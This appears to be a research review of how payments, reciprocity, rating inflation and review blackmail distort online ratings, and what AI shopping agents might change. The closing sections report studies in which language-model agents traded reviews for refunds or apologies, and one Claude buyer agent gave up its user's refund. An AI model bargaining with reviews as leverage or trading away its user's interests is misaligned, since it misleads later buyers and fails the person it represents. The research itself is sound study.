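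A seller who satisfies enough of its customers can profit from paying for honest reviews, even negative ones. Suppose a positive review brings $3 of later profit, a negative one costs $6, and the seller pays $1 for any honest review. A seller who satisfies 90% of customers gains an average of $1.10 per review (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 − 1), while one who satisfies 50% loses $2.50 (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 6 − 1). Only the first seller would make the offer, so the offer is what economists call a signal. A buyer who sees it can conclude that the seller is probably good, even before anyone has written a review.

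The offer no longer signals quality if the seller pays only for positive reviews. Good and bad sellers alike can then get a review worth $3 for $1, so both make the offer and buyers learn nothing from it. The reviews also become less accurate, because a customer with a mediocre experience has to exaggerate how good it was to collect the money. Some Taobao sellers made this kind of offer outside the official system by slipping a note into the parcel. The law also distinguishes between paying for any review and paying only for positive ones.

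Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, tested the theory on almost seven million purchases from 12,857 Taobao sellers between September 2012 and February 2013. They compared sales of the same item by the same seller in months with and without a reward. Sales were about 29% higher with a reward (36% in their published 2020 article). Sellers were also more likely to offer rewards in months when a larger share of their ratings was positive, as we would expect if good sellers have more to gain from feedback.

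A discount of one yuan is too small to explain such an increase, so buyers may well have understood the signal. Ratings without comments also rose by 14% in the months with rewards. Buyers who left these ratings could not collect the reward, so something else had attracted them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that raises sales also produces more ratings without comments. For example, a seller who starts offering a reward may also improve the photos that week, and the researchers could not fully rule this out.

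Rewards raised sales of phones and jeans by about 40% each and sales of cosmetic face masks by 13%, but had no clear effect on sales of memory cards. It makes sense that a signal is worth more for jeans, which a buyer has to try on, than for a memory card. That doesn't explain the smaller effect for face masks, which are also hard to judge before use.

In theory, offering a rebate for feedback may also fail to distinguish good sellers from bad ones. In a model that Li (2010) developed before Taobao introduced its rewards, both kinds of seller may offer the rebate because buyers avoid anyone who doesn't. The resulting feedback still reveals which sellers are bad.

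The rewards made reviews longer, since Taobao paid for detail. The share of purchases followed by a comment of at least 24 Chinese characters rose by about seven percentage points, from an average of around 21%. The share of positive ratings fell by less than 0.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the rewards did not bias feedback, unlike the eBay rebates. They suggest that eBay's buyers had to trust the seller to pay the rebate and may have feared losing it if they complained, whereas Taobao guaranteed payment.

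The guarantee probably matters, but the Taobao data are a poor test of whether payment biases ratings. Almost 99% of the ratings in the sample were positive, so payment could hardly have raised that share. Cabral and Li found their effect among buyers whose orders had arrived two weeks late, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for Taobao's dissatisfied buyers.

### When the other side can answer back

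Until 2008, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other freely, and either could read the other's rating before writing one. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating, then return praise or retaliate for a complaint. If a buyer had nineteen positive ratings and no negative ones, one retaliatory rating would lower their score from 100% to 95%. A buyer who foresaw this had good reason not to mention a late parcel. Positive ratings were also unreliable, since some were given out of politeness in return for a positive rating.

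*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied reciprocity in feedback on eBay and other sites, then tested different feedback rules on people trading in a laboratory. Some rules changed how feedback reached the other trader so that reciprocity would distort it less. Under these rules, ratings were more accurate, buyers trusted sellers more and trade was more efficient. Researchers can see the true quality of each trade in a laboratory, which they rarely can in field data, but laboratory traders have no real business to lose.

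eBay's own solution was the 2008 rule that stops sellers from leaving buyers anything but positive feedback. eBay promised to deal with sellers' complaints about problem buyers itself, and Techdirt's *eBay Bans Negative Feedback For Buyers; Everyone Be Good Now* (2008) called it silly to run a feedback system that allows only positive comments. As a source of information about buyers, the new system was indeed nearly worthless. In exchange, buyers could criticize sellers without risking their own records.

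Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that eBay's market worked better when feedback became more candid, mainly because sellers who could no longer scare buyers into silence treated them better. They found no increase in bad sellers leaving the site, so the improvement came mainly from disciplining sellers, the second of the two functions of ratings, rather than from driving out bad ones.

Sellers can pressure buyers even without the threat of a bad rating. Taobao sellers have their buyers' phone numbers, and Li and colleagues note that some call repeatedly to ask buyers to change a negative rating. Many unhappy buyers there choose "neutral" to avoid trouble. Buyers can also pressure sellers with threats, as in review blackmail.

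### Sealed reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb could not copy eBay's solution, because hosts let strangers into their homes and want to know which guests caused damage. Instead, in July 2014, it adopted sealed reviews, which stay hidden until both sides have submitted or 14 days have passed. Before then, each review became public as soon as its author submitted it, and each side had 30 days to write. Sealing the reviews keeps guests from reading a host's review and retaliating in their own, and keeps hosts from coaxing praise out of guests by praising them first.

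*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an experiment that compared sealed reviews with immediate publication. Sealing reduced both retaliation and the exchange of compliments, and average ratings fell. It also led people to write more reviews, partly because they were curious what the other side had written and had to submit their own to find out.

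Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, report that review rates rose by about 2% among guests and 10% among hosts. The share of reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star.

The average combines two changes that partly cancel out. Sealing reviews let guests safely mention problems they had kept quiet about, such as a dirty bathroom, which lowered ratings. It also prevented guests from answering a host's criticism with one star, which raised ratings. One-star ratings are rare, though, so the 31% drop involved few reviews. If they made up 1.75% of the total, as they did among the guests in the coupon experiment who received no offer, sealing removed about five one-star ratings per 1,000 reviews.

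Losing one undeserved star in the first ten ratings could matter a lot to an individual host. But Fradkin and colleagues found no market-wide reduction in adverse selection, the problem that arises when buyers can't tell bad sellers from good ones. Sealed reviews made the ratings more honest, but didn't change them enough to steer guests away from bad hosts. Sealing reviews also doesn't make it less awkward for guests to criticize someone whose home they have just stayed in.

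### Why ratings drift upward

That awkwardness may explain why ratings on many sites keep rising. Filippas, Horton and Golden's *Reputation Inflation* (2022) shows that buyers' average ratings of sellers became much higher over time in five online marketplaces. On Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, ratings rose from 2005 to 2014, by which time 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 stars, according to Holtz and Fradkin.

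Ratings may have risen partly because freelancers improved or the site became better at matching them with clients. The rest of the increase, which does not reflect higher quality, is rating inflation. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the research, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) estimated that lower standards among raters explained at least 35% to 45% of the increase in the marketplace they studied.

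Their explanation starts from the fact that a bad rating hurts someone. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes two ways this can affect the person giving the rating, who may feel guilty about harming a struggling driver or fear retaliation. But whether a rating counts as bad depends on what everyone else gives. Suppose the average freelancer has 4.0 stars. A client can give a competent freelancer 4 stars without harming them. If a few generous clients push the average up to 4.5, the same 4 stars marks the freelancer as below average and could lose them work. A client who doesn't want that will give 5, which raises the average again for the next client. The average keeps rising this way, slowing only when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

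Inflation makes freelancers harder to tell apart because ratings are capped at 5 stars. An excellent freelancer who already had 5 stars can't go any higher, while an adequate one moves up from 4.5 to join them. If every rating could rise by half a star, clients could correct for the inflation by subtracting half a star. With four-fifths of ratings in the top quarter of a star, clients can learn very little by comparing two freelancers' ratings, and someone new to the platform may mistake a poor score of 4.6 for an excellent one.

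The best evidence for this account comes from the marketplace's new feedback system. At first only the platform saw these ratings, and clients were candid. When the marketplace suddenly made the ratings public, they began to inflate, as Filippas and colleagues had predicted. Publishing the ratings did not improve the work, but it meant that a low rating could harm a seller. The threat of that harm also disciplines sellers, so a platform cannot remove the cause of inflation without making ratings much less useful.

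### What would change with agents

All of this evidence comes from people, so we can only infer what it means for shopping agents, but some of the inferences are encouraging. Airbnb's coupon experiment suggests that if agents got users who don't leave reviews to contribute, the new ratings would include many of the lukewarm three- and four-star opinions that are missing today. An agent may also feel no guilt about a freelancer's lost income and no gratitude for a seller's kind words. If it rated a parcel by comparing the delivery date with the promised one, a two-week delay would count the same whether or not the seller had been charming. If many agents applied a fixed standard, they could slow rating inflation, which depends on raters who hate to give below-average scores.

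How much of this bias carries over to agents depends on whether the user or the agent chooses the rating. An agent that asks its user for a rating and posts the answer passes on any bias from the user's guilt. An agent that chooses the rating itself may still be polite, because developers train language models on human writing and reward them for being agreeable. Even without feeling fear, an agent looking after its user's interests could decide that criticism isn't worth the risk if it knows that a bad review from the host would make the user's next Airbnb booking harder. Sealed reviews would protect against this, just as they do when a guest fears retaliation.

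Payment is the most worrying source of bias because an agent would collect rewards that most people ignore. The buyers in Cabral and Li's experiment did not bid more for a $4 memory stick that came with a $1 rebate. An agent that reads the whole listing and compares final prices would notice the rebate every time and could subtract it from the price. One yuan is poor pay for writing a thoughtful paragraph about jeans, but an agent could fill one with details from the product page with little effort. Rewards for detailed reviews would then stop producing new information.

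Whether the payments also biased star ratings would depend on their terms. If the platform guarantees the same reward for any honest review, an agent has no financial reason to change its rating, and if it felt no gratitude, it might be less biased than the eBay buyers were. If the seller pays only for praise, a human customer will sometimes refuse out of conscience or annoyance, or forget, but an agent instructed only to save its user money would give five stars every time.

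## How does trading a rating for a concession work?

Sellers can start the bargaining by offering to pay for praise, but a buyer with a complaint can also start it, because sellers will often give something up to avoid a bad rating. Some of these bargains are ordinary customer service and others are extortion, and it can be hard to tell which is which from the seller's page.

### Four bargains over a kettle

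Suppose a $15 kettle arrives with a cracked lid and the buyer gives it one star. The seller sends a working kettle, and the buyer changes the rating to four stars because the problem is solved. This is an honest complaint that was resolved, provided the seller would have sent the new kettle whether or not the buyer changed the rating.

The seller might instead offer $5 off the next order for a five-star rating. A buyer who accepts and keeps the cracked kettle has sold a positive rating for a discount. Or the seller might offer a refund only if the buyer deletes the review, which pays the buyer to stay silent. In the fourth case, the buyer falsely claims in a review that the kettle is cracked and demands money to take the review down, which is blackmail.

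The magazine Sixth Tone describes a customer in China who complained online about the facial expression of a shop worker named Wen. The customer deleted the review after Wen called several times to apologize, bought the customer a bubble tea and sent two discount coupons.

The table shows how 50 bargains of each kind would change the page of a seller with 1,000 ratings, 900 of them positive.

| What 50 people do | Positive ratings afterward | What later buyers don't learn |
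|---|---|---|
| Get a working replacement and change a negative rating to positive | 95% | How often the first kettle arrives broken |
| Take a discount and change a negative rating to positive | 95% | That these kettles were broken and stayed broken |
| Take a refund and delete a negative rating | 94.7% | That these customers had a complaint |
| Post a false complaint and delete it for a ransom | 90% | That the seller is paying blackmailers |
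| Post a false complaint and leave it up when the seller refuses | 85.7% | Which complaints are real |

Honest repairs and bought praise produce the same score, so readers can't distinguish them by the average rating. They would need a comment such as "arrived cracked, replaced in three days."

*Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) treats each rating as the seller's true reputation plus an error, and separates random errors from those that shift the average. Random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate. But customers who trade praise or silence for a concession push the average up, and more ratings won't correct this if the same share of new customers makes such trades.

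Platforms have rules for different sides of this trade. TripAdvisor calls it blackmail when a guest threatens a negative review unless the hotel grants a refund, an upgrade or some other request, according to Revinate's *New TripAdvisor Tool Allows Hoteliers to Report Blackmail*. That definition would include a guest whose complaint is true. The Google Maps policy in Google's *Report business conduct* bars businesses from offering payment, discounts or free goods in exchange for a review, or for revising or removing a negative one.

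### What a seller will pay to remove a review

*Decentralizing Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms*, by Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang, works out how much a blackmailer can demand. The model has a seller, one customer, a platform, and a market of later buyers. The product is either good or bad. Later buyers initially believe it is good with probability *a*, and they revise that belief when they see a review from the customer. The seller's future profit, π(*a*), rises with that belief.

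With probability β the customer is malicious and buys the product only if blackmail will earn more than the price. They then post a negative review and demand a ransom, *r*, to delete it. Any other customer buys if the product seems worth the price, then reviews it honestly. Bad products always disappoint, while good ones satisfy a customer with probability θ, so a positive review proves that the product is good. A negative review lowers the market's belief that the product is good from *a* to *a*′, and no review leaves that belief at *a*.

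The seller knows which reviews are malicious but can't easily prove it. The seller can pay, leave the review up, or report it, which takes time and trouble, denoted *c*. The probability that the platform rules in time to prevent the damage is γ, and the probability that it recognizes a malicious review is δ, so a report succeeds with probability γδ. The platform never mistakes an honest review for a malicious one.

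Suppose a bad review would cost the seller $200 in future profit and a report costs $10. The platform rules in time in half of cases and recognizes 80% of malicious reviews, so a report succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A seller who reports the review can expect to lose the $10 and 60% of the $200, or $130 in all. The seller will therefore pay up to $130, and a blackmailer who knows these numbers will ask for exactly that. The paper's formula gives the same answer if later buyers' beliefs are held fixed:

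*r* = (1 − γδ)[π(*a*) − π(*a*′)] + *c* = 0.6 × 200 + 10 = 130

After paying $15 for the kettle, the blackmailer is $115 ahead. If reports succeeded less than 5% of the time, each would save the seller, on average, less than the $10 it costs. The seller would stop reporting, and the ransom would be the full $200.

By the same reasoning, an honest customer has more leverage than a blackmailer. The platform won't remove a true complaint, so the seller gains nothing by reporting it and would pay up to $200 to make it disappear. A customer who asks only for a $15 refund is asking for far less than that.

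### How later buyers' suspicions change the price

The $200 can vary, because a bad review does less damage if readers suspect blackmail. In the full model, later buyers can't see how sellers respond to blackmail, so they interpret negative reviews based on how they expect sellers to respond.

Suppose readers initially think a kettle is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller's future profit is $1,000 times the probability they assign to it being good. For every 200 blackmailers there are 1,000 ordinary shoppers, of whom 500 buy. A good kettle disappoints 100 of those buyers, and a bad one disappoints all 500. If sellers ignore blackmail, all 200 blackmailers also post negative reviews, which are false when the kettle is good. Good kettles then get 300 negative reviews and bad ones get 700, so a reader who sees a negative review gives the kettle a 30% chance of being good. The seller's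 future profit falls from $500 to $300, which is the $200 loss in the simple case.

If sellers report blackmail and 40% of reports succeed, 120 of the 200 false reviews stay up. Good kettles then have 220 negative reviews for every 620 that bad ones have, so the chance that a kettle with a negative review is good falls to 26%. The remaining reviews are more believable, so each one costs the seller $238, and the ransom rises from $130 to about $153.

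If later buyers believe that sellers always pay, they will take every remaining negative review as honest. The chance then falls to 17%, a bad review costs $333, and a seller could end up paying as much as $210. Papanastasiou and colleagues get the $153 by assuming that when more than one set of expectations is self-consistent, the one best for the seller prevails, which isn't guaranteed in real markets.

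These shifting beliefs also explain why a slow or inaccurate reporting system can be worse for sellers than none. Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time and succeeds just over half the time. About 100 of the 200 false reviews stay up, each of those costs the seller $250, and the ransom is about $225 (0.5 × 250 + 100). With no reporting system, the ransom would be $200. It is higher with one because readers trust the remaining reviews more, and the seller's only alternative to paying is expensive and unreliable. If a report costs just $10, the ransom exceeds $200 only when between about 5% and 8% of reports succeed, so this is mainly a danger where reporting takes a lot of work.

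### Why fairly rare blackmail does the most harm

In the model, sellers lose most when blackmailers are a small to moderate share of customers and when buyers are unsure about the product. A review can't do much damage if buyers have already made up their minds. If later buyers in the kettle example were already 99% sure that the kettle was good, a negative review would cost the seller only about $13, less than the blackmailer would have to pay for the kettle.

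Blackmailers can demand more when they are rare, because readers believe negative reviews when few of them are false. With no reporting system, 50 blackmailers per 1,000 ordinary shoppers could each get $286 from the kettle seller, but 1,000 blackmailers could each get only $77. The expected ransom, meaning the ransom multiplied by the share of customers who are malicious, peaks in this example when blackmailers are about 35% of all visitors. The paper states that the expected ransom keeps rising as blackmailers become more common, but this contradicts its formula, in which the ransom falls to zero when every customer is a blackmailer.

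Blackmail also affects prices. In one of the paper's numerical examples, sellers who rarely meet a blackmailer keep their price low and sometimes pay a ransom of up to two and a half times that price. When between about 15% and 70% of customers are malicious, a seller does better by raising the price until blackmail is unprofitable. Ordinary customers then buy less and leave fewer honest reviews, so buyers learn more slowly which products are good. Above 70%, negative reviews have so little influence that the seller can return to the normal price.

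This defense works only if the ransom is not much higher than the price. To use it, the kettle seller would have to charge more than $130 for a $15 kettle, so paying the occasional ransom is the only realistic choice.

### Letting sellers take reviews down

Taobao has tried a different approach, letting sellers remove a review immediately and checking it later. If Taobao decides the review was honest, it restores the review and charges the seller a penalty.

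The penalty has to be high enough to stop sellers from deleting honest complaints. In the earlier simple case, a bad review costs the seller $200 and the platform rules in time in half of cases. A seller who deletes an honest review therefore has a 50% chance of keeping it down until it can no longer hurt them. That chance is worth $100, so the penalty must be at least $100.

If a seller deletes a malicious review, there is a 20% chance that the platform wrongly judges the review honest. The seller then pays the $100 penalty and has a 50% chance of suffering the $200 loss, so the expected cost of deleting is 0.2 × (100 + 0.5 × 200) = $40. A blackmailer can therefore get no more than $40, compared with $130 when sellers have to report such reviews instead. Allowing for buyers' changing beliefs raises these limits to about $65 and $153.

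Speed hardly matters under this rule. If the platform ruled in time in only 10% of cases, the ransom under ordinary reporting would rise to $194. With seller removal, the platform could raise the penalty to $180, and the ransom would still be $40. Rulings must still be accurate, and the penalty must be moderate. At $500, the fear of a wrong ruling would push the ransom up to $120, and above $900 sellers would be too afraid to remove any reviews. The published version, *Improving Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023), reaches the same overall conclusion, and in its online appendix the best penalty is the lowest one that protects honest reviews.

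The rule's main weakness is that it assumes the platform never mistakes an honest review for a malicious one. If the platform made that mistake 30% of the time, the minimum penalty would have to rise from $100 to about $186. The rule also fails if the platform investigates only when a customer objects, since few people would notice that a review of a $15 kettle had disappeared. Papanastasiou and colleagues support their case with theory and simulated examples but give no data on how Taobao's version worked.

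### Blackmail on Taobao, in hotels and on Google Maps

The best count of real cases comes from Taobao. Papanastasiou and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Zhang, Chen and Wu, which found that about 26,000 sellers in one product category faced at least one blackmail attempt during six months of 2012. The citation doesn't include the total number of sellers in the category, so the rate is unknown.

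Some of the blackmailers were professionals. SHINE's *Negative feedback used to extort web merchants* describes the first joint operation by Taobao and the police, who caught seven people suspected of demanding money to change their reviews. Sellers said these "critics" had threatened them with more bad ratings unless they sent money and products. Taobao penalized 65,000 buyer accounts and intercepted more than 100,000 malicious orders in 2012, according to BIIA's *Landmark verdict in China court convicts online malicious feedback blackmailers*.

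A Taobao executive said that telephone complaints about malicious feedback and extortion fell by more than 90% by the end of that year. Taobao had also opened a direct reporting channel, so some sellers may have stopped calling. The problem didn't go away. At public hearings that Taobao held in 2018, sellers said they dealt with such attacks every day and often paid because they feared losing sales while the platform decided. In a Shenzhen court case from the same year, a customer had extorted five times the price of a laptop from its seller.

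Evidence from hotels is much weaker. The British Hospitality Association told the UK's competition regulator in 2015 that all of its members had suffered from "blackmail, malicious or patently false reviews". The association is a trade body with an interest in the matter, and its claim doesn't separate extortion from ordinary unfair reviews. TripAdvisor, which has reasons to play the problem down, called blackmail "an occasional concern" among owners.

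TripAdvisor's reporting tool lets a hotel report a threat before the guest posts a review. In the model's terms, this makes the platform faster, because it can start investigating before the review does any damage. The tool could also help a hotel discredit a guest with a real complaint, especially since TripAdvisor's definition of blackmail doesn't depend on whether the complaint is true.

Blackmailers on Google Maps don't need to buy anything. Google's *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile* describes a sudden burst of one- and two-star reviews, followed by a demand for money, goods or services. The demand often arrives through a separate messaging app, with a warning of worse to come, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches New Maps Feature to Help Businesses Report Review-Based Extortion Attempts*. In the fall of 2025, Google added a form for reporting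 these scams. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Negative Review Extortion Scams Reporting Form Seems To Work* (2025) relays an account of one business whose fake reviews came down after a report, which is encouraging but only an anecdote.

### When traders can take a rating back

Many platforms have let traders withdraw a rating after settling a dispute, to give sellers a reason to fix the problem. Until 2008, eBay withdrew feedback if the buyer and seller both agreed. A seller who received a negative rating could therefore give the buyer a negative rating in return, then offer to cancel both. A 2007 advice column recommended this tactic to eBay sellers.

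*Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2018) tested such rules in a laboratory. An earlier draft, *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (2015), gives the details. Students traded for 60 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each trade, the buyer chose whether to pay 100 tokens while the seller chose a quality between 0% and 100%. Each percentage point cost the seller one token and gave the buyer three. The buyer and seller then rated each other and got a second chance to pay or to improve the quality. In some groups, they could then agree to turn all negative ratings from that trade into positive ones.

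This last option made people behave worse from the start. Buyers initially paid in 57% of trades, compared with 80% in groups without the option, and average initial quality was 33% instead of 43%. Sellers who delivered less than 40% quality received a positive final rating 48% of the time, compared with 2% in the other groups. Yet the overall mix of final ratings was almost the same with and without the option, so a platform that tracked only average ratings would have missed this worse behavior.

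Buyers who had paid usually refused to withdraw a complaint unless they got better quality, even though refusing left a negative rating on their own record. Buyers who hadn't paid were much more willing to trade withdrawals. Something similar may have happened on eBay itself. In data on 573,567 transactions from June 2007, sellers who had retaliated were more likely to ask for a withdrawal but no more likely to get one. About 16% of buyers' negative ratings had disappeared within roughly four months, some by agreement and others for reasons such as unpaid orders.

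Letting buyers withdraw ratings did little harm when only buyers gave them, as on most shopping sites. Buyers used their ratings to bargain, starting with a negative rating in 69% of trades, compared with 29% when they couldn't withdraw it. Of the sellers who received a negative rating, 72% improved the quality, and buyers withdrew 59% of the negative ratings. The final ratings were about as often negative and about as informative as they were without withdrawal, and average quality was roughly 48% in both cases.

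That is encouraging for cases where an honest complaint leads to a repair. But sellers in the experiment could only improve the product. They couldn't offer a refund for silence or a discount for praise, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when sellers can.

A small change to the rule fixed the problem for markets where both sides rate. In *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* (2023), Bolton, Breuer and colleagues let each trader decide separately whether to change the rating they had given, once both had agreed to allow revisions. Traders could no longer withdraw a rating on the condition that the other trader did the same, and the distortion disappeared. Buyers initially paid 11 percentage points more often than in groups with no withdrawal. The researchers also found that all the platforms they had surveyed earlier had abandoned mutual withdrawal. eBay now lets sellers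 ask buyers to revise their feedback, a feature it introduced with a limit of five requests per 1,000 ratings received.

### What cheap, persistent agents would change

The model doesn't address whether shopping agents actually bargain with ratings, but it suggests what would happen if they did. It leaves out the time haggling takes. With agents to do the haggling, even the $40 ransom possible under seller removal would be worth pursuing.

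Agents could also change how well reporting works. The table starts from the $130 case and again holds later buyers' beliefs fixed.

| Change | Platform rules in time | Platform recognizes blackmail | Cost of a report | Most the seller will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | $10 | $130 |
| Agents word their threats more carefully | 50% | 30% | $10 | $180 |
| A flood of reports slows the platform | 10% | 80% | $10 | $194 |
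| Both of these | 10% | 30% | $10 | $200 |
| The seller's agent prepares the reports | 50% | 80% | $1 | $121 |
| The platform uses AI to rule at once | 100% | 80% | $10 | $50 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that making reports easier to file helps sellers only slightly, whereas faster rulings help a lot. Careful wording can make rulings less accurate because a sentence like "I'd be happy to update my review once this is resolved" could come from an honest customer or a blackmailer. But a platform could spot an account that makes the same offer to 300 sellers.

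Making repeated demands can reduce how much a blackmailer gets from the first one. The model assumes a review stays down once the seller has paid. If instead a new demand followed half of all payments, a seller who paid would still face an expected cost of $65 (half of $130), so the most they would pay the first time would fall from $130 to $65.

Sellers' agents could also have a policy of refusing every demand and reporting the review. At a ransom of $130, reporting costs no more on average than paying. If the blackmailer asks for only $100, reporting costs the seller an average of $30 more each time, but the policy still saves money overall if it deters more than 23% of attempts. A person worried about tomorrow's sales may find it hard to refuse, but software can follow the rule every time. The policy only works if blackmailers find out about it, and the model can't represent this because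 its seller meets only one customer.

Honest complaints are probably a bigger concern than blackmail, since every disappointed customer with an agent could offer to withhold a negative rating in exchange for a concession. Suppose a bad seller charges $15, disappoints half of its 1,000 customers, and gets 200 positive and 100 negative ratings, or 67% positive. If it fully refunds 90 of the 100 critics in exchange for their silence, it spends $1,350, or 9% of its revenue, and its score rises to 95%. A seller who satisfies 80% of customers and doesn't pay for silence might show only 89%, as in the earlier example of customers who don't leave ratings.

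Refunds could also partly replace ratings. If agents got refunds for all 500 disappointed customers, the bad seller would lose half its revenue and might have to improve or close, whatever its rating. Later buyers would also risk less, because they could expect their money back. This depends on agents complaining about every faulty product and on sellers paying without asking for anything in return. A refund also doesn't make up for a kettle that starts a fire, and buyers still need earlier customers to report such dangers.

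Blackmail could become so common that nobody believes negative reviews, which would make threats worthless. This can happen only if many sellers refuse to pay. As long as sellers pay quietly, the false reviews are taken down and the negative reviews that remain are honest. Readers then have good reason to believe them, so sellers still fear new threats.

In the kettle example, even if every blackmail demand were refused, there would have to be more than 6,300 blackmailers per 1,000 ordinary shoppers before a negative review cost the seller less than $15, the price of the kettle. Blackmail would then no longer pay. But an honest complaint would hurt the seller no more than a false one, so the fear of a bad review would no longer give the seller enough reason to spend $15 replacing a broken kettle.

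## Do AI agents bargain with ratings?

AI agents have demanded money to delete a review and traded reviews for apologies, but only in role-played disputes where researchers had made the reviews one of the issues to negotiate. Nobody appears to have documented a shopping agent doing either in a real purchase. The evidence on what agents would do if nobody raised the subject of reviews is indirect and comes mostly from tests of how they bargain for a user.

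### A quarrel over a $75 jersey

The role plays all use a scenario from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text conversations about a purchase gone wrong. The buyer paid $75 for what they believed was a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey, a gift for a terminally ill nephew, but received another player's jersey. The seller believes the listing never promised a particular player and says all sales are final. The buyer has already posted a review calling the seller a "LIAR AND A CROOK", and the seller has posted one calling the buyer a fraud. They now have to settle whether the seller gives a refund, whether either withdraws their review, and whether either apologizes.

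More than 4,000 people took part, most of them arguing with another person. Each first divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most to them, then earned a bonus of up to $3 based on the points they won. About 18% of the conversations between people ended with someone walking away, which paid only 70 cents.

Some participants used the reviews as threats. In a conversation in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025), the seller offers $50 for the returned jersey and suggests that both sides drop their reviews. The buyer wants the full $75. The seller then threatens to "update" the bad review, the buyer threatens to post a screenshot of the listing next to theirs, and the seller soon walks away. Neither study counts how often people traded a review for something else, so we don't know how common such offers are in this setting.

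### What a deleted review is worth

The points roughly measure how much people value a review. The table shows average points for buyers in the original collection and for the 164 people who played the seller in a later experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026).

| Issue | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for getting it | 39 for avoiding it |
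| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 for keeping it up | 30 for removing it |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 for removing it | 16 for keeping it up |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15 |

If half a refund is worth half the points, the average buyer would delete the review for about a quarter of the jersey's price (14/57), or $18. The average seller would pay up to 78% of the price (30.3/38.9), or $58. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, so there is a lot of room for a deal. These prices are only illustrative, because the real stakes were a bonus of a few dollars.

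Some of the buyer's 14 points reflect concern for strangers. One participant wanted to keep a bad review up because "He's a crook and will defraud others". An agent told only to get the user's money back would delete the review for any payment, so the $18 minimum would no longer apply.

### Language models in the same dispute

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran 250 disputes with each of four language models, which played both sides. They gave every agent a personality and a list of priorities. The agents' willingness to settle varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never walked away, while GPT-4.1 did so in 22% of disputes and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%. The rate in the human conversations used for comparison was 13%.

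In one dispute between two copies of Claude, the seller's agent offered to remove its review if the buyer apologized and removed theirs first. The buyer's agent said it would give up a refund if the seller apologized, and they settled on those terms, with both reviews removed. A real buyer would have lost $75, and later customers wouldn't have seen the buyer's warning. The buyer's agent prioritized clearing the buyer's name, which wouldn't matter on the many shopping sites where sellers can't criticize buyers.

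In a second comparison, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that people spent much of the conversation on facts, such as what the listing said, while the language models moved to proposals sooner and made more concessions. GPT-4o mini was relatively quick to answer a calm message with a threat or an appeal to rules, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely did. Yet the same Claude model's messages were the angriest in the 2025 study, so an agent that sounds angry may still be the easiest to settle with.

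The Hale and Gratch experiment comes closest to testing an agent against a real seller. GPT-4o played the buyer against people who learned only afterward that it was an AI. In one dispute, the agent wrote, "I can't remove my review without compensation", and asked for a partial refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The seller offered a full refund for the returned jersey if the buyer deleted the review and apologized. The agent agreed to return the jersey but refused to apologize. The seller then broke off the negotiation, leaving the agent with nothing, and wrote that loyal customers would recognize the buyer as one of many who "try to get over on small businesses".

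Of the 164 disputes, 87 (53%) ended without a deal, about three times the rate when both sides were people, even though walking away now paid nothing. That rate probably overstates how badly an ordinary shopping agent would do, because Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer partly to create conflicts that needed a mediator. Still, the result suggests that bargaining with a review can backfire when the seller is a human with some pride.

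Another person or GPT-5 mediated some of the disputes. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it proposed a partial refund, with both sides "updating your reviews to reflect the resolution". Later customers can still learn from an updated review that the wrong jersey arrived, so updating is much better for them than deletion. In another message, it suggested that both sides post "neutral" updates, which could hide how unhappy the buyer had been. Disputes with the AI mediator failed slightly less often than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

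### Would an agent bring up the review by itself?

All these agents had instructions that listed the reviews among the issues to settle. A shopping agent sent to get a refund for a cracked kettle would have no such list. A good test would give that agent the complaint and a working review form, without mentioning that it could use the review to influence the refund, and count how often it offered a good rating or threatened a bad one. *BazaarBench* (2026) already provides much of the setting, a simulated marketplace in which AI agents trade with each other and both sides can leave ratings.

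The best available substitute is SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) that tests how well agents represent a user. It has 252 situations, including defective products, hotel disputes and medical bills, each played against seven tactics. The agent is given the terms its user will accept and some private facts it shouldn't reveal. It has up to ten turns to make offers, share documents, consult the user or end the talks. The other side follows fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent.

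One of the seven tactics is stonewalling, in which a company says its offer is final and that nobody else can help, and ignores evidence such as a receipt. But the company will pay more if the agent escalates by asking for a supervisor or some other higher review. Across 17 models, agents escalated in 56% of these cases, with rates ranging from 7% for the smallest Qwen model to 75% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Many agents therefore missed even a legitimate way to press a complaint, and such agents may not think of using an online review either.

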